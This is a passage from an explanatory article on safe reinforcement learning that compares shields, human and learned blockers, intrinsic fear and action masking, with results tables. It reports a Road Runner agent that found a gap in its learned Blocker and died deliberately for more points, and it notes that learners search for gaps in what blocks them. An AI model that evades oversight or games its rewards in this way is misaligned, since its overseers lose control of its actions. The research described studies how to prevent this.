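Krasowski and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of safety, under which an action is safe only if it leaves the agent with another safe action. The lamb's block on inhaling does not meet this definition, because it prevents the immediate harm at every tick while the lamb runs out of oxygen.

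Alshiekh and colleagues also suggest letting the agent rank its actions, so that the shield can carry out the highest-ranked safe one. If a lamb in the stream ranked inhaling first and walking second, the shield would block inhaling and the lamb would walk out.

The algorithm needs an accurate enough description of the world to plan. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding* generates this description automatically from the simulated world's program and computes the shield once, before training. One of its test worlds is a slippery cliff beside lava. An agent that can slip may have no risk-free action, so the user can set how much risk the shield permits. As with the goats and the red grass, even a small risk adds up over many steps. The software also needs a simulated world to generate the description from, and a robot on a real hillside doesn't have one.

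### How the methods compare

Krasowski and colleagues tested the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and keeping a small drone hovering in one spot despite random disturbances. They used five versions of standard learning algorithms and ten training runs for each combination.

None of the agents with a block ever left the safe region. On the drone task, three of the five unblocked versions still had violation rates of 94 to 96 percent when tested after training. The table gives average scores on that task for three of the versions, where higher is better. Two use PPO, the algorithm that also trained the goats. One of these picks from a short list of actions and the other from a continuous range. The third version uses TD3, another standard algorithm.

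| Algorithm | No block | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous range | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, list of actions | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement worked best on average. Its scores average −0.18 over all five versions, while projection's average −0.24. But no method was best in every case. With PPO and a list of actions, the unblocked agent scored slightly higher than all the blocked ones and stayed safe in the final test. Blocking such an agent's actions matters mainly during training, when the unblocked agents violated the limits.

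Blocked agents generally learned at least as fast as unblocked ones, probably in part because they had fewer actions to explore. In principle, blocking could also slow learning, because an unblocked agent can learn from the results of unsafe actions.

These were small problems with a known model, and the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that model and the sensors. If a drone's sensors misjudged its height by more than the designers had assumed, the safety function would check the wrong situation. A safety function can also be too strict. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car whose safety function keeps it at the side of the road forever.

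### When a person does the blocking

Many dangers are easier to recognize than to define. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) therefore had a person watch an agent learn to play Atari games and block any action about to cause a catastrophe. Two of the researchers did this, watching every frame of the slowed-down game for the first 4.5 hours of training.

The program recorded each situation, the action the agent proposed and whether the person blocked it. Saunders and colleagues used these records to train a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then took over from the person for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. The researchers set it to block in doubtful cases, because a missed catastrophe was worse than an unnecessary block.

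Losing a video game harms nobody, so the researchers declared certain events to be catastrophes:

| Game | Catastrophe | What happened to a blocked action | Catastrophes with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | Paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | Replaced by "up" | 0 |
| *Space Invaders* | Agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Same action without firing | 0 |
| *Road Runner* | Agent loses a life on the first level | Agent had to choose again | About 1 per 10,000 frames |

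Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In *Road Runner*, they died about once every 200 frames. Blocking made deaths there 50 times rarer but did not eliminate them.

The Blocker stayed fixed once it had taken over, whatever the agent learned, so it meets the strict definition of a negative reflex. Unlike the goats' red gene, which spread because goats without it died, the Blocker learned from catastrophes that a person had stopped in time. The method needs no early deaths, provided the person recognizes the danger and can react fast enough. Saunders and colleagues made this easier by choosing only catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment.

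The *Pong* Blocker also worked with agents it had not been trained on. One of them had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, and the Blocker stopped it every time.

*Road Runner* was harder because the agent could score more by dying. If it lost a life at the right moment, it could repeat part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. The Blocker's training examples must have included few, if any, cases like this, and it did not block the behavior. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

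Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labeled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. A learner that gains from a forbidden act will in effect search for gaps in whatever blocks it, but a goat that got nothing from red grass would have no reason to search for gaps in its red gene.

The other problem is labor. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person has to spend as

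time per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × number of attempts needed as examples.

For *Pong*, that was 0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples, or about 4.4 hours. Attempts were frequent because the agent was still a beginner. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. At that rate from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent can walk off ledges in many different rooms, the researchers estimate it would take at least a year.

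Blocking can also keep the agent away from situations that the Blocker needs as training examples. In *Space Invaders*, the agent starts on the left. After the person had blocked and penalized it for shooting the left barrier, it stayed at the edge of the screen and rarely went near the other two barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that labeling would take 70 hours at that rate, so they started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right.

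The second agent in *UniIntervene++*, the intervention agent, is meant to reduce this demand for labor. According to the paper, most earlier methods leave a person to watch the robot, decide when to step in and make the correction. The intervention agent takes over all three tasks. It also keeps learning alongside the policy, which makes it less like a reflex than the Blocker was. This lets it adapt when the robot starts to behave differently, but it can also learn something wrong, which is presumably one reason to keep the person as a backup.

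### Agents that forget what is dangerous

Saunders and colleagues found that a large penalty did not fully replace a permanent block. Their agents had the same human overseer at first, and afterward received a penalty for each catastrophe but no block. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could win in a game. The agents became much more careful but never stopped causing catastrophes.

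Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, explain why. An agent that learns with a neural network typically trains on a store of recent experiences. Once it has learned to avoid a catastrophe, it stops collecting examples of it, and the old ones drop out of the store. Without those examples, further training on the situations the agent still meets can distort the network's estimates for the catastrophe. The agent may then return to its old behaviour, suffer the catastrophe again and have to relearn to avoid it. This cycle is the "Sisyphean curse" of the title. The frog animat would not have this problem, because it keeps a separate table entry for each pattern and action.

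Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a game that has an obvious solution. An agent stands on a slope between positions 0 and 1 and moves about 0.01 left or right each turn. Its reward is its position, but it falls off if it goes beyond 1. It should therefore move right when it is low on the slope and left when it gets near the edge. A standard deep learning agent quickly learned to do this, but with more training it came to move right wherever it stood, which takes it from the middle of the slope over the edge in about 50 turns.

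Their remedy was a second network, which estimates the probability that a catastrophe is only a few steps away. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe situations from separate stores, so the dangerous ones never disappear. The agent subtracts this "fear" from the value it learns toward:

reward + best estimate at the new position − *λ* × fear at the new position,

where *λ* sets the strength of the fear. On the slope, every agent with this addition stopped falling within 14 runs. In a game of balancing a pole on a cart, the network sometimes signaled danger only in the last five moves, when the pole could no longer be saved. Lipton and colleagues therefore trained it to look 20 moves ahead. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, fear raised the score but hardly changed the number of deaths.

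Fear of this kind works like the deer's aversion to the smell of wolf, because it changes the reward without blocking any action. Unlike the deer's aversion, it has to be learned from catastrophes, so it can keep them from recurring but can't prevent the first death. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) applies this idea to an agent that uses its memory of earlier encounters to set its level of fear.

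Saunders and colleagues measured the forgetting itself. After their blocked agent had mastered *Pong*, they counted how often it still tried to enter the forbidden zone:

| Agent | Attempts per game |
|---|---|
| Still learning, choosing partly at random | 0.012 |
| Still learning, always taking its top choice | 0.079 |
| No longer learning, choosing partly at random | 0.003 |
| No longer learning, always taking its top choice | 0 |

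Random choice alone cannot explain the attempts, because they became more frequent when the researchers removed random choice and left learning on. In the agent that was still learning, the probability of a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and 30 percent.

Fixed circuits can help even when the first mistake is not fatal, because a learner can forget what it has learned. A block outside the learner stays the same when the learner changes. If the goats lived longer and their networks forgot, even the yellow gene might be useful, because it would save a goat from repeatedly relearning to avoid bad grass. Turning learning off also prevents forgetting, but then the agent can no longer adapt.

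### Which action should get the credit?

When a block changes an action, the learner can update either the action it proposed or the one it carried out. The 2020 animat model left this choice open. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options.

Suppose a cleaning robot stands at the top of a staircase and can drive forward or turn. A block replaces "forward" with "turn", and each turn costs one point. Both estimates start at zero, and later rewards do not matter. After enough practice, the estimates would settle as follows, with a penalty of 10 points in the second and fourth cases:

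| What the robot updates | Forward | Turn | If someone removes the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −1 | −1 | Has no preference |
| Proposed action, with a penalty | −11 | −1 | Turns |
| Executed action | 0 | −1 | Drives down the stairs |
| Both, with a penalty for the proposal | −11 | −1 | Turns |

In the third case, the robot keeps proposing to drive forward because it never learns anything about doing so. Masking would also leave the estimate for "forward" at zero, since the robot could not choose that action.

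*Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises that the critic, the part of an agent that estimates how good actions are, should learn from the executed action and not only from the proposed one. This keeps its estimates true to what happened. Krasowski and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the algorithm. With random replacement on the drone task, they measured these scores and the share of steps in which the block had to intervene:

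| What the agent updates | PPO score | PPO interventions | TD3 score | TD3 interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.13 | 2% | −0.19 | 12% |
| Proposed action, with a penalty | −0.11 | 0% | −0.21 | 13% |
| Executed action | −0.42 | 82% | −0.18 | 7% |
| Both | −0.38 | 32% | −0.21 | 6% |

The PPO figures are for the version that chooses from a list of actions. PPO assumes that its training data come from its current policy. If the data contain actions that the block chose, its updates go wrong, and the agent in the third row kept proposing unsafe actions most of the time. TD3 can learn from actions that another policy chose, so it does well when trained on the executed actions. Krasowski and colleagues recommend penalizing the proposed action where possible, and training on the executed action only with algorithms that, like TD3, can learn from another policy's actions. They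 also warn that the agent could exploit a badly chosen penalty or neglect its task because of it.

The same choice arises in methods that rely on human corrections. *UniIntervene++* mentions two such methods: RLIF, which punishes the agent when a person steps in, and HIL-SERL, which stores the person's corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience. Punishing the agent for the intervention has the advantage that the person's own action need not be good.

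### Taking the block away

An agent that makes no mistakes while a block is in place may have learned to avoid them, or the block may only have prevented them. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) tested this by training agents with a mask that blocked invalid actions and then removing it.

The agents played a simple strategy game in which a worker collects resources. At each step, the agent had to select one square of the map and give an order to the unit there. Usually only two squares held a unit it could command, and the mask ruled out the others. Without the mask, a random selection was valid 12.5 percent of the time on the smallest map, which had 16 squares, and 0.35 percent of the time on the largest, which had 576.

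| Map | Score with mask | Score after removing mask | Selections of an invalid square per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

The last column gives the errors after the mask was removed, in games of at most 200 steps. Huang and Ontañón point out that the agents still did something useful without it. They could because the game ignored invalid orders and let them try again. If an invalid order had been fatal, hardly any agent would have lasted more than a few steps, even on the smallest map.

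A policy network gives each action a score, then converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Masking replaces a forbidden action's score with a huge negative number, which makes the action's probability practically zero. Huang and Ontañón show that the learning update for the original score is then also zero, so the agent doesn't learn to favor or avoid the action.

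Suppose four actions start with a score of 1 and one of them is masked. Training raises the best permitted action to 5 and lowers the other two to −1. With the mask, the agent picks the best action 99.5 percent of the time. Without the mask, the forbidden action keeps its score of 1 and becomes the second most likely choice, with a probability of 1.8 percent. If that action were fatal, the agent would have a 16 percent chance of surviving a hundred such decisions. In a real network, the same connections serve many situations, so training can also unintentionally raise or lower the forbidden action's score.

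Huang and Ontañón also trained agents without a mask, penalizing them for invalid orders instead. On the smallest map, the best of these agents also scored 40, but on the larger maps none averaged more than 1 point. On the largest map, they needed at least 7,000 steps to find their first reward, compared with about 350 for agents with the mask. So even where nothing is dangerous, a mask can save trials by removing most of the useless attempts, as a sucking reflex does.

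An agent is most likely to behave safely later if its dangerous actions are both blocked and penalized, because it learns from each attempt without carrying it out. Alshiekh and colleagues still say that the shield must stay on after training, since a penalty does not guarantee that the final policy contains no unsafe actions. The *Pong* agent, which had both a block and a penalty, attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 games while it was still learning. At that rate, without the block, it would have had about a 30 percent chance of surviving a hundred games if the first catastrophe were fatal.
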